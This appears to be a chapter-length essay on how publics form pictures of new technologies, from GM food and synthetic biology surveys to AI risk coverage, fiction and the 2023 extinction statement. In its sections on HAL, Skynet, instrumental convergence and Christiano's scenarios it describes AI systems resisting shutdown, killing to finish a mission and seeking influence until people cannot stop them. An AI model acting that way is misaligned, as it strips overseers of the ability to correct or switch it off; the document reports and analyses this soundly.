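No single method can follow all four steps, so Wagner and colleagues combined three. They used policy analysis to date the political disputes, media analysis to measure the coverage, and two surveys from the Eurobarometer, the European Commission's series of opinion polls, to record what people believed. The first survey took place in October and November 1996, according to CORDIS's *Europeans and modern biotechnology*, and the second in 1999. Two surveys three years apart can show whether countries that had just begun to argue about GM food differed from those that had argued about it for years, or not at all, but they cannot show one country passing through all four steps.

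### Dolly and the growth of opposition

The news of Dolly, the cloned sheep, came in February 1997, between the two surveys. Gaskell (2000), in *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union*, describes how the same three or four photographs appeared around the world with much the same commentary. One British headline celebrated a world first, but within a day the press had turned to "Hitler's dream", and within three days to eugenics and designer babies. Gaskell and his colleagues found no article that imagined cloning Einstein or Leonardo. This looks like convergence, but it took three days and followed hardly any divergence, and the theory does not specify how long a step should last.

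The 1999 survey asked 16,082 people aged 15 and over whether each of seven uses of biotechnology was useful, risky, morally acceptable and worth encouraging. Only three of the sixteen possible combinations of yes-or-no answers were common. Supporters saw a use as beneficial and safe, risk-tolerant supporters saw a risk but accepted it, and opponents saw a risk and no benefit and thought the use morally wrong. Gaskell's headline figures cover only the "decided public", the people whose answers fit one of these patterns. The table also gives his figures for the whole sample, and its last row is 100 minus their sum.

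| View of GM food | Decided public, 1996 | Decided public, 1999 | Everyone, 1996 | Everyone, 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters | 31% | 22% | 16% | 10% |
| Risk-tolerant supporters | 30% | 25% | 16% | 11% |
| Opponents | 39% | 53% | 20% | 24% |
| None of these patterns | – | – | 48% | 55% |

Gaskell concludes that a majority of Europeans had come to oppose GM food. That is true of people who had decided, but among all respondents the share of opponents rose by only four points. Support fell more, from 32% to 21%, and many people ended up with no clear pattern of answers. If awareness simply gave people opinions, the last row should have shrunk. It grew instead, perhaps because people held several pictures at once, as they would during divergence, but it also includes people who skipped a question.

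Opposition to medical uses of genetics stayed low even as support for GM foods fell. Among the decided public, opposition to genetic tests for inherited disease rose from 7% to 8%, and opposition to medicines made with modified bacteria rose from 9% to 13%. Gaskell suggests that the BSE (mad cow disease) crisis had made people more sensitive about what they ate, and that they saw no benefit to themselves in the first GM foods.

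Responses to a set of survey statements about GM food are better evidence of convergence. Nine in ten opponents agreed that it "threatens the natural order", as did 65% of risk-tolerant supporters and half of the outright supporters. People on both sides seem to have pictured GM food as a disturbance of nature and disagreed about whether that was a reason to stop. However, the phrase came from the survey, so the responses don't show how many people would have chosen it themselves.

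Opposition varied widely between countries. Opponents made up 25% of the decided public in the Netherlands, 70% in Austria and about 80% in Greece. The Greek public had become much more critical since 1996, which Gaskell tentatively attributes to an intensive national campaign that led to supermarket boycotts. This roughly fits the theory.

Austria fits less well. Torgersen and Seifert (1997) surveyed Austrians in late 1994, before the main controversy, and found that support for genetic engineering was already low by European standards. Yet people knew very little about it and rated its risks as comparatively low. Torgersen and Seifert suspected that the low support came from a general wariness of new technology. If they were right, many Austrians opposed genetic engineering before they had a definite picture of its dangers, and the images that came later gave them reasons for a reluctance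 they already felt.

By 2002, gene technology in Sweden was becoming an area of society like any other and no longer got "existential" headlines, according to Vetenskap & Allmänhet, a Swedish organisation that promotes dialogue between researchers and the public. But a European survey reported in FoodNavigator's *Europeans still largely oppose GMOs, says new report* (2006) found that people still widely saw GM food as useless, morally unacceptable and a risk to society.

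### Do only modified tomatoes contain genes?

One item in the 1996 and 1999 surveys has become the standard illustration of the theory. It asked whether it was true or false that ordinary tomatoes do not contain genes, while genetically modified tomatoes do. The statement is false, since all tomatoes have genes. In 1996, about a third of respondents across the EU believed it, about a third rejected it and the rest did not know.

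The belief that ordinary tomatoes have no genes makes sense if someone has learned the word "gene" from news about genetic modification. In those stories, scientists put genes into food, so a gene sounds like an additive. The surveys included a related statement, that eating a genetically modified fruit could modify a person's own genes, which makes a gene sound something like an infection.

Wagner and colleagues compared such beliefs with the record of policy and media activity and found that belief followed media attention. Under the deficit model, more coverage should reduce these beliefs, because it gives people more information. The theory explains the result through the people who answer "don't know". Suppose, with invented figures, that 30% of a country believes the statement before a controversy, 30% rejects it and 40% does not know. After a year of headlines, the shares are 45%,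 35% and 20%. A pollster who counts only correct answers would report a small gain in knowledge. Wagner is interested in the larger group that has formed a picture of the technology, even though that picture is wrong.

This result warrants caution because it rests on only fifteen countries, which differ in schooling and food culture as well as in news coverage. Some respondents had also probably never thought about tomatoes and genes until the interviewer read out the sentence, and agreed because it sounded plausible. In European focus groups of the period, people readily admitted that they did not know how genetic modification differed from grafting or ordinary breeding, so few of them can have firmly believed that ordinary tomatoes have no genes.

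The belief also does little to explain the growth in opposition. Across the EU, the share of people who correctly rejected the statement hardly changed between 1996 and 1999, while support for GM food fell by a third. *Cultural context and attitudes towards GM food* (Papastefanou, Springer and colleagues, 2003) found that knowledge affected rejection of GM food in West Germany but not in Greece, where negative beliefs about it mattered more. Correcting the tomato error might therefore have changed some minds in West Germany but very few in Greece.

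### A wrong picture that works

Wagner later called this kind of understanding vernacular science knowledge, by analogy with the everyday language people speak at home. He argues that a scientifically false image can still work as knowledge because people use it in everyday conversation rather than in a laboratory. A geneticist who thought that ordinary tomatoes had no genes would soon get results that made no sense. But two neighbours who thought so could discuss the new tomato purée, understand each other and decide whether to buy it, and nothing that happened afterwards would show them that they were wrong.

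The image also gives people an idea of what has changed (something foreign is in the food), what might go wrong (it could get into us) and what they can do about it (buy the kind without it). The correct account, that breeders have always altered genes and engineers now do so more directly, is much less useful to a shopper.

This is a good description of how people use such images, but calling the images "knowledge" is generous. Someone relying on the neighbours' image would worry about eating genes, although ordinary food contains them, and would not think to ask whether pollen from a GM crop might reach the next field. The image probably did not mislead people in this way in the 1990s, because they did not rely on it alone. Gaskell's surveys and focus groups found Europeans asking why companies were in such a hurry, who needed the new foods, and whether any expert on television was still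 independent of industry. When British supermarkets withdrew GM products, mainly to protect their competitive position, people took it as proof of danger. "We've been eating these unsafe things for years and nobody told us," they said in the focus groups. They were right that nobody had told them, but the withdrawal was poor evidence that the food was unsafe.

### Synthetic biology, known only from the newspaper

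The surveys were done in the middle of a controversy, when it was too late to find out what people had thought at the start. In 2008 Kronberger and colleagues tried to observe how people make sense of a new technology from the beginning. They chose synthetic biology, the design and construction of new biological parts and organisms, because almost nobody outside the field had heard of it. Scientists wrote press releases about their work, four Austrian journalists turned these into articles in the style of their own papers, and eight groups, with 49 members in all, read and discussed the articles.

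The members of each group already knew one another. The researchers expected four of the eight groups to have a stake in biotechnology. They thought the students and an economic interest organisation would probably favour it, and that an environmental organisation and a religious development organisation would probably be critical. The other four, including a family organisation and two sets of rural friends or neighbours, had no obvious stake. None of the groups could define synthetic biology when they arrived. Everyone marked on a chart how positive and how certain they felt, read one to four of the articles, talked, and marked the chart again. The moderators mentioned biotechnology only if a group had already brought it up.

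The researchers counted scientific words such as "DNA" and words from the earlier controversy, such as "cloning" and "genetic manipulation". The scientific words outnumbered the others by 17 to 1 in the press releases and by 2 to 1 in the articles. In the group discussions, the words from the controversy outnumbered the scientific ones by 3 to 1. All eight groups talked about subjects such as designer babies, cloning and GM food, though none of these appeared in the articles. Some scientists had hoped that the public would compare synthetic biology with nanotechnology, which had a better reputation, but it came up only twice.

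Reading and talking made people more certain. On a scale from 0 (complete certainty) to 200 (complete uncertainty), the critical groups went from 143 to 60, the supportive groups from 125 to 63, and the groups with no stake from 150 to 98. On average, people did not become more favourable or more hostile to the technology. Before the discussion, no group's average differed measurably from neutral. Afterwards, the students and the economic group were in favour and the environmental group was strongly against. The religious group, which had only four members, also moved against, but the change just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Three of the four groups without a stake stayed neutral.

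The groups named much the same benefits, such as medicines and fuel, and much the same risks, including bioterrorism and the escape of artificial organisms, but they interpreted the information differently. The supportive groups found the articles neutral apart from some scaremongering, while the critical groups found them "euphoric", and the religious group called them advertisements. The researchers reached 35 people by telephone two weeks later. Everyone from the critical groups who gave an opinion was still pessimistic, while nobody from the supportive groups was pessimistic.

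This is good evidence against the hope that information and discussion will win people over, but it is a weaker test of anchoring. Synthetic biology is closely related to genetic engineering, the articles used some of the older vocabulary, and Austria had been through an especially fierce argument about GM food, so any other comparison would have been surprising. Because no group read the articles without discussing them, the researchers cannot say whether the reading or the discussion made people more certain.

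A familiar comparison can be available for years without a controversy following, as happened with synthetic biology. In the Austrian and German focus groups reported in *The synthetic biology puzzle* (Starkbaum, Braun and Dabrock, 2015), participants favoured introducing the technology gradually, with attention to who would benefit. Five years later, Bauer and Bogner (2020) wrote in *Let's (not) talk about synthetic biology* that there was still no broad public debate about it. At the events organised to start one, participants said less about risks and ethics than in earlier debates on biotechnology, and more about social progress.

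### Is the theory more than a description?

Critics have raised objections like these against social representation theory as a whole since the 1980s. The psychologist Gustav Jahoda, among others, complained that the theory defined a representation so vaguely that it was hard to tell one from an attitude, a belief or simply culture. Moscovici replied that he had left the definition open on purpose, because a strict one would have cut off research on something nobody yet understood well. That answer was reasonable for a new field, but less so after several decades. The four steps are an improvement because researchers can count images and date news coverage, though coders must still decide when two images are the same.

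The vagueness makes a second problem worse. If a representation includes feelings, it is bound to correlate with attitudes, so finding a correlation explains little. In *What do we expect from robots?*, Brondi, Pivetti and colleagues (2021) asked 422 young Italians for the words that "robot" brought to mind. Those who described robots as concrete and part of everyday life also liked them more and accepted them more readily in every kind of work the study covered. That picture may have made them like robots more, or people who already liked robots may have chosen friendlier words.

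A related charge is that researchers describe what people thought and then fit the theory to it. Almost any comparison can count as anchoring once somebody has made it. Kronberger and colleagues can partly answer this charge because they named two candidate anchors in advance and chose their groups by the opinions they expected each to hold. Defenders can also say that description is useful. A poll that measured only support for GM food would have missed that half of its supporters thought it threatened the natural order.

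The best reply to the criticism that the theory predicts little comes from a study of bird flu. *Collective symbolic coping with disease threat and othering* (2013) used the four steps to predict when people would push the threat onto foreigners, the "not me, others" response that Joffe described. The researchers expected this during divergence, when people are unsure what to think. They identified the steps from media coverage, then surveyed people just after divergence and again a year later, asking which countries had had human victims. They measured how far people pushed the threat away by counting the countries they ticked that had had no victims. People's aversion to germs and preference for hierarchy between groups together predicted this count in the first survey, but not a year later. This result supports the theory and could have gone against it, but many things besides the stage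 of a debate change in a year, and two surveys cannot separate their effects.

### What would count against the theory in the case of AI

The theory makes different predictions from the deficit model when applied to expert warnings about AI. The table lists these predictions and the results that would refute them.

| Stage | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | After a jump in coverage, fewer people answer "don't know", and mistaken images spread along with correct ones or faster | "Don't know" answers stay level, or only correct beliefs become more common |
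| Divergence | People explain the warnings through technologies and stories they already know, including some that the news they read did not mention | People who read the same report mostly keep to its terms |
| Convergence | The variety of images in people's own words rises and then falls, and those who fear AI and those who welcome it come to share the same few | Variety keeps growing under years of heavy coverage, or each camp has images of its own |
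| Normalisation | Coverage becomes less alarmed even if experts' estimates of the danger do not fall | The tone of coverage follows the experts' estimates |

The synthetic biology groups suggest a further prediction, that reading and talking about the warnings should make people more certain and make groups with a stake in AI disagree more. If well-informed groups of every kind all became more worried, or all became less worried, the theory would be wrong about how information affects opinion.

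Researchers could also write an AI equivalent of the tomato item, such as "An AI system could act against people's wishes only if it were conscious." The experts' argument does not require consciousness, but an AI with a mind of its own is easier to picture, so agreement with the statement should rise when warnings are in the news and be highest in places the warnings have only recently reached. If agreement fell as coverage grew, the deficit model would explain the result better.

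Before looking at the answers, researchers would have to write down the length of each step, the list of images and the events that count as restarting the process. Otherwise these tests would mean little, because AI changes from year to year, and if the images did not converge, a defender could always say that a new model had restarted the process.

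## Robots in fiction and the first news of AI warnings, up to 2022

Cinema audiences had watched machines turn on people for decades before well-known scientists began to warn, in 2014, that something similar might really happen. The public therefore already had a category for the danger and an image of it. By contrast, when genetically modified food became news in Europe, most people had no picture of a gene and had to borrow one from something else they knew. People who study AI risk have argued since 2014 about whether the image from films helps anyone understand the warnings.

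### Who is to blame in four famous stories

Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) is about a creature rather than a machine. Victor Frankenstein makes him, runs away in disgust, and leaves him to people who beat him or flee from him. The creature is not cruel at first and becomes a murderer only after this treatment, so the fault lies first with Victor for refusing to look after him.

Karel Čapek's Czech play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot", from a term for forced labour. Its robots are artificial workers made of something like flesh. A factory sells them in huge numbers, and governments arm them as soldiers. One of the factory's scientists makes some of them more human to please a visitor who pities them. The robots revolt and kill everyone except one man. Like Shelley's creature, they have a grievance, and their revolt resembles a workers' revolution.

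HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), runs a spacecraft on its way to Jupiter. When two astronauts suspect a fault and plan to disconnect it, HAL kills all but one of the crew so that it can finish the mission, not out of hostility toward them. Obozintsev (2018), in *From Skynet to Siri*, a thesis on AI in the news, recalls the 1984 sequel's explanation that officials had ordered HAL to hide the purpose of the mission from the crew, although HAL's basic programming was to process information openly and accurately.

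In *The Terminator* (1984) and its sequels, the American military puts a computer network called Skynet in charge of its defences because computers react faster than people and make fewer mistakes. Skynet becomes self-aware, its operators try to switch it off, and it sets out to exterminate humanity. The Terminators are its robot soldiers.

People bear some of the blame in all four stories, through neglect, greed, secrecy or haste. Shelley's creature and Čapek's robots resent how people treat them, whereas HAL and Skynet act to avoid being switched off, which is closer to what AI researchers worry about. The later films portray the machines more sympathetically. HAL helps a second crew escape even though HAL itself will be destroyed, and in *Terminator 2* a reprogrammed Terminator protects the boy whose birth the first one tried to prevent.

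### How far the killer robot is an English-language image

Western stories about intelligent machines mostly feature very aggressive figures like the Terminator, according to the Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), while Japanese fiction more often presents them as friends or tools, such as Doraemon, a robot cat who helps a schoolboy. The difference is one of emphasis, since Western audiences also have friendly robots and Japanese audiences have seen the Terminator. Hollywood did most to spread the figure of the rebellious robot, though it had appeared earlier in the Czech play *R.U.R.*

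Opinion seems to differ in the same direction. Cave, Coughlan and Dihal (2019), in *Scary Robots*, asked people in Britain about the idea that AI might become "the perfect friend". They had meant it to be hopeful, but 30% of respondents were concerned and only 11% excited. The researchers note that people in Japan and South Korea are much more positive about AI as a friend. Fiction may be one reason, but friendly cartoon robots could as easily reflect a country's attitudes as cause them.

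The evidence for China concerns news more than fiction. Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* describes a study in which Weili Wang and colleagues compared AI coverage in Britain, China and India from 2011 to 2022. They found that debates about AI tended to reflect each country's own priorities, hopes and fears. Chinese readers may therefore have met AI mainly in stories that were not about rebellion, but a study of news cannot show what they would picture on hearing that AI might escape human control.

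The killer robot does not dominate depictions of AI everywhere in the West either. *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?* examined 818 images that German newspapers and magazines printed with articles on AI in 2019, 2022 and 2023, and found more human figures than robots.

### The warnings of 2014 and 2015 reach the newspapers

In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that a machine far more capable than people might pursue a goal that conflicts with human survival, and that people might get only one chance to set the goal correctly. That autumn Elon Musk called AI humanity's biggest existential threat, and in December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. Bill Gates soon said he was concerned too. Musk and Hawking were much more famous than Bostrom, and their remarks were short enough to put in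 a headline.

Bostrom's argument changed when it reached the news. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) quotes a 2015 New York Times article about what worried Musk and Hawking. Its writer explained that the nearer of their two fears was that people were building machines that could make decisions like humans but "don't have morality". Bostrom's argument is about goals. A machine could know everything philosophers have written about morality and still pursue a harmful goal, because knowing what people value is different from acting on it. A machine without morality is easier to imagine because it resembles a ruthless person.

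News stories about AI were often illustrated with robots from films. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, organised an open letter on AI safety in January 2015. The institute's Emilia Javorsky recalls in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that, in the early days, every article about its work on AI risk included a Terminator. British tabloids often used the same robot to illustrate harmless AI news, according to Cave and colleagues.

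Obozintsev argues that news stories misrepresented Musk, Gates and Hawking in ways that could frighten people. All three had signed the open letter, which called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", and Musk later told Fortune that he did not want to stop AI development. The complaint is fair about how some journalists described what the three men wanted done, but less convincing about the danger, because Musk and Hawking had said that AI might threaten humanity's existence. Somebody can believe that and still want the research to continue.

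A second campaign added to the confusion. In July 2015 Hawking and Musk signed an open letter against autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person's decision. Campaigners already called these weapons "killer robots". The following month a New York Times article raised the prospect of a "'Terminator'-like battlefield". Readers saw much the same names and the same robot in coverage of two different problems, weapons that do exactly what an army wants and systems that nobody can stop.

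### What most AI news was about

The Terminator pictures were memorable but not typical of the coverage as a whole. Fast and Horvitz collected more than 3 million New York Times articles published between January 1986 and the middle of 2016, and picked out the paragraphs that mentioned artificial intelligence or robots, a little over 8,000. They paid three people to read each paragraph, rate how optimistic it was about AI, and note which hopes and fears it contained. One of the fears was loss of control, for which the researchers gave Skynet, the AI in the Terminator films, as an example.

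Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the thirty years. Coverage of both kinds rose steeply from late 2009. According to HackerNoon's summary of the work, *Long-term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, AI's share of all articles was more than four times as large in 2016 as in 2009. The share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control more than tripled between the 1980s and the last years of the study. In 2010–2015, "doomsday" became one of the subject labels most associated with AI, along with "driverless vehicles" and "empathy".

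The tripling is based on only 231 paragraphs over thirty years in which readers found loss of control, and a paragraph counted if just one of the three readers marked it. When the researchers tested this rule on another fear, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the paragraphs counted did not express that fear. They also found a similar rise in Reddit posts between 2010 and 2015, which makes a quirk of one newspaper less likely, though Reddit users don't represent the general public.

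The trend began before Musk and Hawking. In 2009 the New York Times reported that computer scientists were debating whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control. Horvitz himself helped lead their discussions. The link between AI and science fiction in the newspaper's subject labels peaked in the early 1990s. Loss of control was therefore becoming a more common subject in AI news as science fiction became less typical.

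Obozintsev studied how journalists framed AI, meaning which aspects of it they made stand out. Researchers who study science news use a standard list of eight frames. One of them, called "Pandora's box", "Frankenstein's monster" or "runaway science", covers stories in which a technology may get out of control or lead to disaster. The "social progress" frame covers stories in which a technology solves problems or improves lives. A single story can contain both frames.

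In a random sample of 64 news stories from three American newspapers and CNN between 2007 and 2017, 43 (67%) used the social progress frame and 21 (33%) used the Pandora's box frame. Nine stories referred to fictional AI, and five of them used the Pandora's box frame. Journalists usually mentioned the Terminator in articles about weapons and HAL in articles about machines that sound or think like people, so they seem to have chosen the film to suit the subject.

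The figure of a third would deserve little trust by itself, because the two people who sorted the stories agreed on Pandora's box only slightly more often than chance would predict. But Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, found the same share, 33%, in 114 American stories published in 2020, with much better agreement. They found social progress in 55% of the stories.

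British coverage was more favorable to the industry than many engineers believed. Nielsen reports that nearly 60% of British news articles on AI in 2018 were about companies' products, initiatives or announcements, and that a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Some computer scientists complained to Nielsen that the press was obsessed with killer robots, perhaps because they remembered the articles that annoyed them most.

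### What people in Britain hoped and feared

Cave and colleagues found that the British public was not mostly optimistic about AI, even though news coverage was. They surveyed 1,078 people online through a panel that a market research company ran for the BBC, and weighted the answers to match the British population. Only the roughly 85% who had heard of AI answered the remaining questions. They saw eight statements in random order, four that the researchers considered hopes and four that they considered fears, and said whether they had come across each one, how they felt about it and how likely they thought it was.

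| AI might… | Had heard this | Concerned | Excited | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| replace the need for humans in jobs, relationships and socialising | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% |
| make daily life easier by doing more tasks | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% |
| enable computers to become more powerful than us | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% |
| strengthen our military with smarter weapons | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% |
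| cater to us so well that we prefer it to people | 20% | 51% | 8% | 18% |
| transform medicine so that we could live forever | 19% | 21% | 25% | 19% |
| become the perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 11% | 18% |
| enhance our bodies until we are more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 8% | 12% |

The columns for feelings and likelihood count only people who chose one of the three points nearest the end of a ten-point scale, so they leave out milder opinions. Among those counted, more people were concerned than excited about six of the eight statements, including two of the supposed hopes.

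The third statement, which the researchers call "Uprising", is the closest to the experts' warnings. It says that computers will become more powerful than people. It was well known and widely feared, and nearly twice as many people thought it likely as unlikely (30% to 16%). But it doesn't mention robots or killing, and someone could agree with it while thinking of a bank's software refusing a loan. We therefore can't assume that all of the 45% who were concerned feared extinction.

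Before a survey showed them any statements about AI, 622 people described it as they would to a friend. A quarter mentioned robots, while 42% gave a plausible account of computers that learn, think or make decisions. Nearly 8% expressed anxiety instead of explaining anything, some with a single word such as "creepy". Only 14 people (about 2%) mentioned fiction, two of whom named the Terminator, though others may have had fiction in mind without writing it down.

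Tabloids do not seem to have been the main source of the idea either. People with less education and lower incomes were less likely than better-off people to have heard that computers might become more powerful than us (39% compared with 47%), though the researchers had expected them to know the idea from the tabloids' Terminator pictures.

About 62% disagreed that they could influence how AI develops. "Who is going to ask me?" one person wrote. Others said the technology would advance whatever anyone did, a view the Minnesota truck driver also expressed in 2026.

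### American opinion before ChatGPT

Three US polls described by Obozintsev gave very different impressions of how frightened people were. In a 2015 Monmouth University poll, 44% of respondents were very or somewhat worried about AI as a threat to humanity. In a 2016 poll for CBS News, only 15% considered advancing AI dangerous, while 53% considered it important. Morning Consult polled 2,200 people in 2017, and 50% agreed that "artificial intelligence is humanity's greatest threat".

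Opinion probably did not swing that far in two years. People tend to agree with a statement that a pollster reads to them, and it is hard to believe that half of Americans had compared AI with nuclear war and concluded that AI was worse. Only 12% of respondents in the Monmouth poll and 15% in the Morning Consult poll had heard a lot about AI. The answers suggest that people would accept the idea of a serious threat when someone proposed it but had not settled on a view.

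In March 2020, Brewer and colleagues asked 1,936 American adults for the first thing that came to mind when they thought about AI. The largest group, 554 people, mentioned robots. Another 203 mentioned science fiction, including 35 who named the Terminator or Skynet, and 56 mentioned AI taking over or ending the world. Pandora's box ideas, which also included surveillance and lost jobs, appeared in 13% of answers, and social progress appeared in 9%. News coverage that year featured social progress more often than Pandora's box ideas, so people must have drawn on something else as well. Films are one possible source, and another is a general distrust of new technology, of the kind Torgersen and Seifert suspected in Austria.

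### Does watching science fiction change opinions?

Brewer and colleagues found no overall link between watching science fiction and being wary of AI, though there should be one if films supplied the fear. How often people watched science fiction was unrelated to their support for AI in March 2020, and it did not predict how that support changed among the 1,205 people who answered again six months later.

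Watching science fiction did seem to matter in combination with other habits. Among people who often followed technology news, regular viewers of science fiction had a predicted support score of 2.89 on a scale from 0 to 4, against 2.30 for people who did not watch it. Among regular viewers, the predicted score was 1.77 for those who often talked about technology with friends or family and 2.65 for those who never did. Perhaps cheerful news made the frightening films seem far-fetched, while people kept talking about the frightening ones with friends and family. That is a guess, since nobody recorded the conversations. The combinations also explained less than one percentage point of the differences in support.

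Political scientists Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young describe an experiment on autonomous weapons in Good Authority, a site where academics write about politics. They asked 1,000 Americans for their views on the weapons. Calling them "killer robots" for some participants made no difference, as Carpenter had also found in an earlier survey. Asking half the participants first which science fiction films they had seen made no overall difference either. But the keenest science fiction viewers were more opposed to the weapons than other people, and more so when they were asked about the films first.

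Carpenter and Young conclude that most people feared the weapons for reasons of their own, since few cited science fiction when they explained their views. This is persuasive about the label but less so about the films, because people are often unaware of where their ideas come from. Someone who has known the Terminator since childhood could be influenced by it without a reminder from the survey.

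### Is the danger like *The Terminator*?

Many people who warn about AI wish journalists would stop mentioning the *Terminator* films. In March 2021 the journalist Matt Yglesias played a clip from *Terminator 2* on a podcast and asked Kelsey Piper, who writes about AI risk, whether that could really happen. Piper replied that the danger did not look much like the film, and that audiences who think of robots with a "deep loathing for humanity" will find the whole subject ridiculous. In a 2018 conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer Sam Harris had called the Hollywood version a "cartoon fear", and Yudkowsky complained about journalists putting the Terminator on every article.

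A pseudonymous writer, skluug, answered them in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where people concerned about AI risk often discuss how to explain it. Skluug argued that the film and the real concern both rest on the possibilities that people will build AI more powerful than themselves and that it won't share their goals. Someone who asks whether the danger is like *The Terminator* is asking whether machines might exterminate humanity, not whether the film's time-travel plot could happen. An expert who says no and then describes machines exterminating humanity will leave the listener confused, or suspicious that the expert is hiding something.

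The script supports skluug on malice, since Skynet does not hate anyone. In the first film a soldier explains that it "saw all people as a threat", and in the second it fights back after its operators try "to pull the plug". AI researchers call this instrumental convergence. Whatever a system's goal is, the system will usually do better at it if nobody switches it off, so very different goals can lead a system to resist being shut down. Other films, such as *The Matrix*, do feature contempt for humanity.

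But Piper knew the subject well and still remembered the film as a story about loathing, and Harris seems to have done the same. If they came away with an impression of malice, most viewers probably did too. The critics object to that impression, regardless of what is in the script. Javorsky makes the same point in Scientific American, writing that people asked to imagine a powerful AI tend to think of a machine with a "Machiavellian soul".

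The complaint about robot bodies is similar. Skynet, the real villain of *The Terminator*, is a computer network that hardly ever appears on screen and has no more of a body than a chatbot. But a network is hard to photograph, so newspapers printed pictures of the robot, a literal case of objectification. Cave and colleagues worry that such images make people think of "gun-toting killer robots" and overlook harms that already exist, such as biased algorithms. The images could also make people overlook loss of control itself, if it begins with software on an ordinary server.

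The comparison with fiction is most misleading about consciousness. In *Terminator 2*, the disaster begins when Skynet becomes self-aware. The experts' argument doesn't require AI to become conscious, since a system can resist being switched off without experiencing anything. People who learned from the film to watch for AI becoming conscious might feel safe as long as it seemed to have no inner life.

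Critics of the Terminator comparison also object that catastrophe might come gradually, through many systems, rather than in one sudden revolt. Dylan Matthews of Vox made this case using two scenarios from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. In the second, AI systems seek influence until people can no longer stop them. Matthews took "influence" to mean persuasion, but Christiano replied that it included control of the military, and that this scenario "really is more like Terminator". The first scenario is much less like the film. skluug accepts that the film gives humans an unrealistically good chance against the machines, but thinks this makes the real danger worse than the film's, not unlike it.

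skluug cites the philosopher Toby Ord on two 1998 films, *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, which helped win political support for tracking asteroids. They are a weaker precedent for AI warnings than they seem. Audiences knew that such collisions happen because astronomers had watched a comet hit Jupiter in 1994, but nobody had seen an AI revolt. Ord himself doubted that other causes could repeat the films' success.

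The film and the expert warnings share their most important feature, a system that people give power to and then cannot switch off. Experts who deny any likeness are wrong about the film and make their own position harder to follow. Experts who simply agree that the two are alike leave listeners thinking that the warnings also involve a machine waking up and a metal skeleton. Yglesias's question needed an answer that accepted the comparison on loss of control and rejected the rest of the story.

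### Does the image make people believe the warnings less?

Piper worried that the Terminator makes the danger seem silly, while skluug hoped it would make the danger seem important. Research up to 2022 offers only indirect evidence for either view, because the studies measured support for AI or worry about it and did not test whether the Terminator image changed how likely people thought a catastrophe was.

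The closest study is *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021), an experiment that was part of the March 2020 survey. All 1,936 participants read a definition of AI. They were randomly assigned to also read that AI "could spell the end of humanity", that it could improve lives, both, or neither. They saw either no picture or one of three sets: the voice assistants Siri and Alexa, two friendly household robots, or a Terminator with the Skynet logo, and Ultron, a villain from the *Avengers* films.

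The pictures had a small effect, but only when combined with the text. Support for AI was lowest, at 2.22 on the scale from 0 to 4, among people who read the warning and saw the film villains, and highest, at 2.70, among those who read about benefits and saw Siri and Alexa. If the Terminator made a warning laughable, people who saw the two together should have dismissed the warning. There is no sign that they did, which is weak evidence against Piper. But 2.22 is still slightly more favourable than neutral, and people can turn against a technology because a picture makes them uneasy, without believing the technology will kill them.

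Obozintsev had tried something similar with 176 students, who read one of four versions of a news article about software that recognises emotions. Neither the Pandora's box version nor the social progress version changed how worried they were or how safe they thought AI was. Students who read both sides felt more hopeful and enthusiastic, but this was the only effect among about a dozen outcomes tested, so it could easily be chance. The Pandora's box version was a mild warning at best, about intrusive employers and insurers. Yet when the students wrote down what AI made them think of, many described it taking over the world, and some simply wrote "The Terminator". They already had that idea before the study, and such a mild article was unlikely to change it.

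Mentioning a film does not show that someone is afraid of AI. In the 2020 survey, people whose first thought was a Pandora's box idea supported AI less than others did, but people whose first thought was science fiction did not differ from everyone else. Only about 1% of respondents mentioned both. Someone who answers "Skynet" may be frightened, joking or just naming the most famous example, and the answer alone doesn't show which.

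## The 2023 extinction statement and its comparison with pandemics and nuclear war

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. On 30 May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement about the risk of human extinction from AI, and general news outlets reported it the same day. Until then, people who heard such warnings had mostly compared them with films. The statement instead compared the risk with pandemics and nuclear war.

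### Two open letters in ten weeks

An earlier letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, did not mention extinction. It called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to force them to stop if they would not. The letter asked whether people should let machines spread propaganda, automate all jobs, develop minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", or risk losing control of civilisation. Readers could easily imagine the first two outcomes, although nobody had seen the last two.

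The letter argued that society had paused dangerous technologies before, and a footnote gave the examples of human cloning, heritable changes to human genes, eugenics, and gain-of-function research, which can involve making viruses more dangerous in order to study them. People can decide not to do these things, so the comparison suits a demand to stop. Few readers of the news coverage are likely to have noticed the comparison, because the examples were in a footnote.

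The March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems eventually drew more than 31,000 signatures, but not many of the early ones came from the leading laboratories, according to *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023). The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, wrote a 22-word statement that people in those laboratories would sign. It says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale ...". The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, told Roose that the statement was deliberately short because experts who shared a general concern disagreed about the specific risks and what to do about them.

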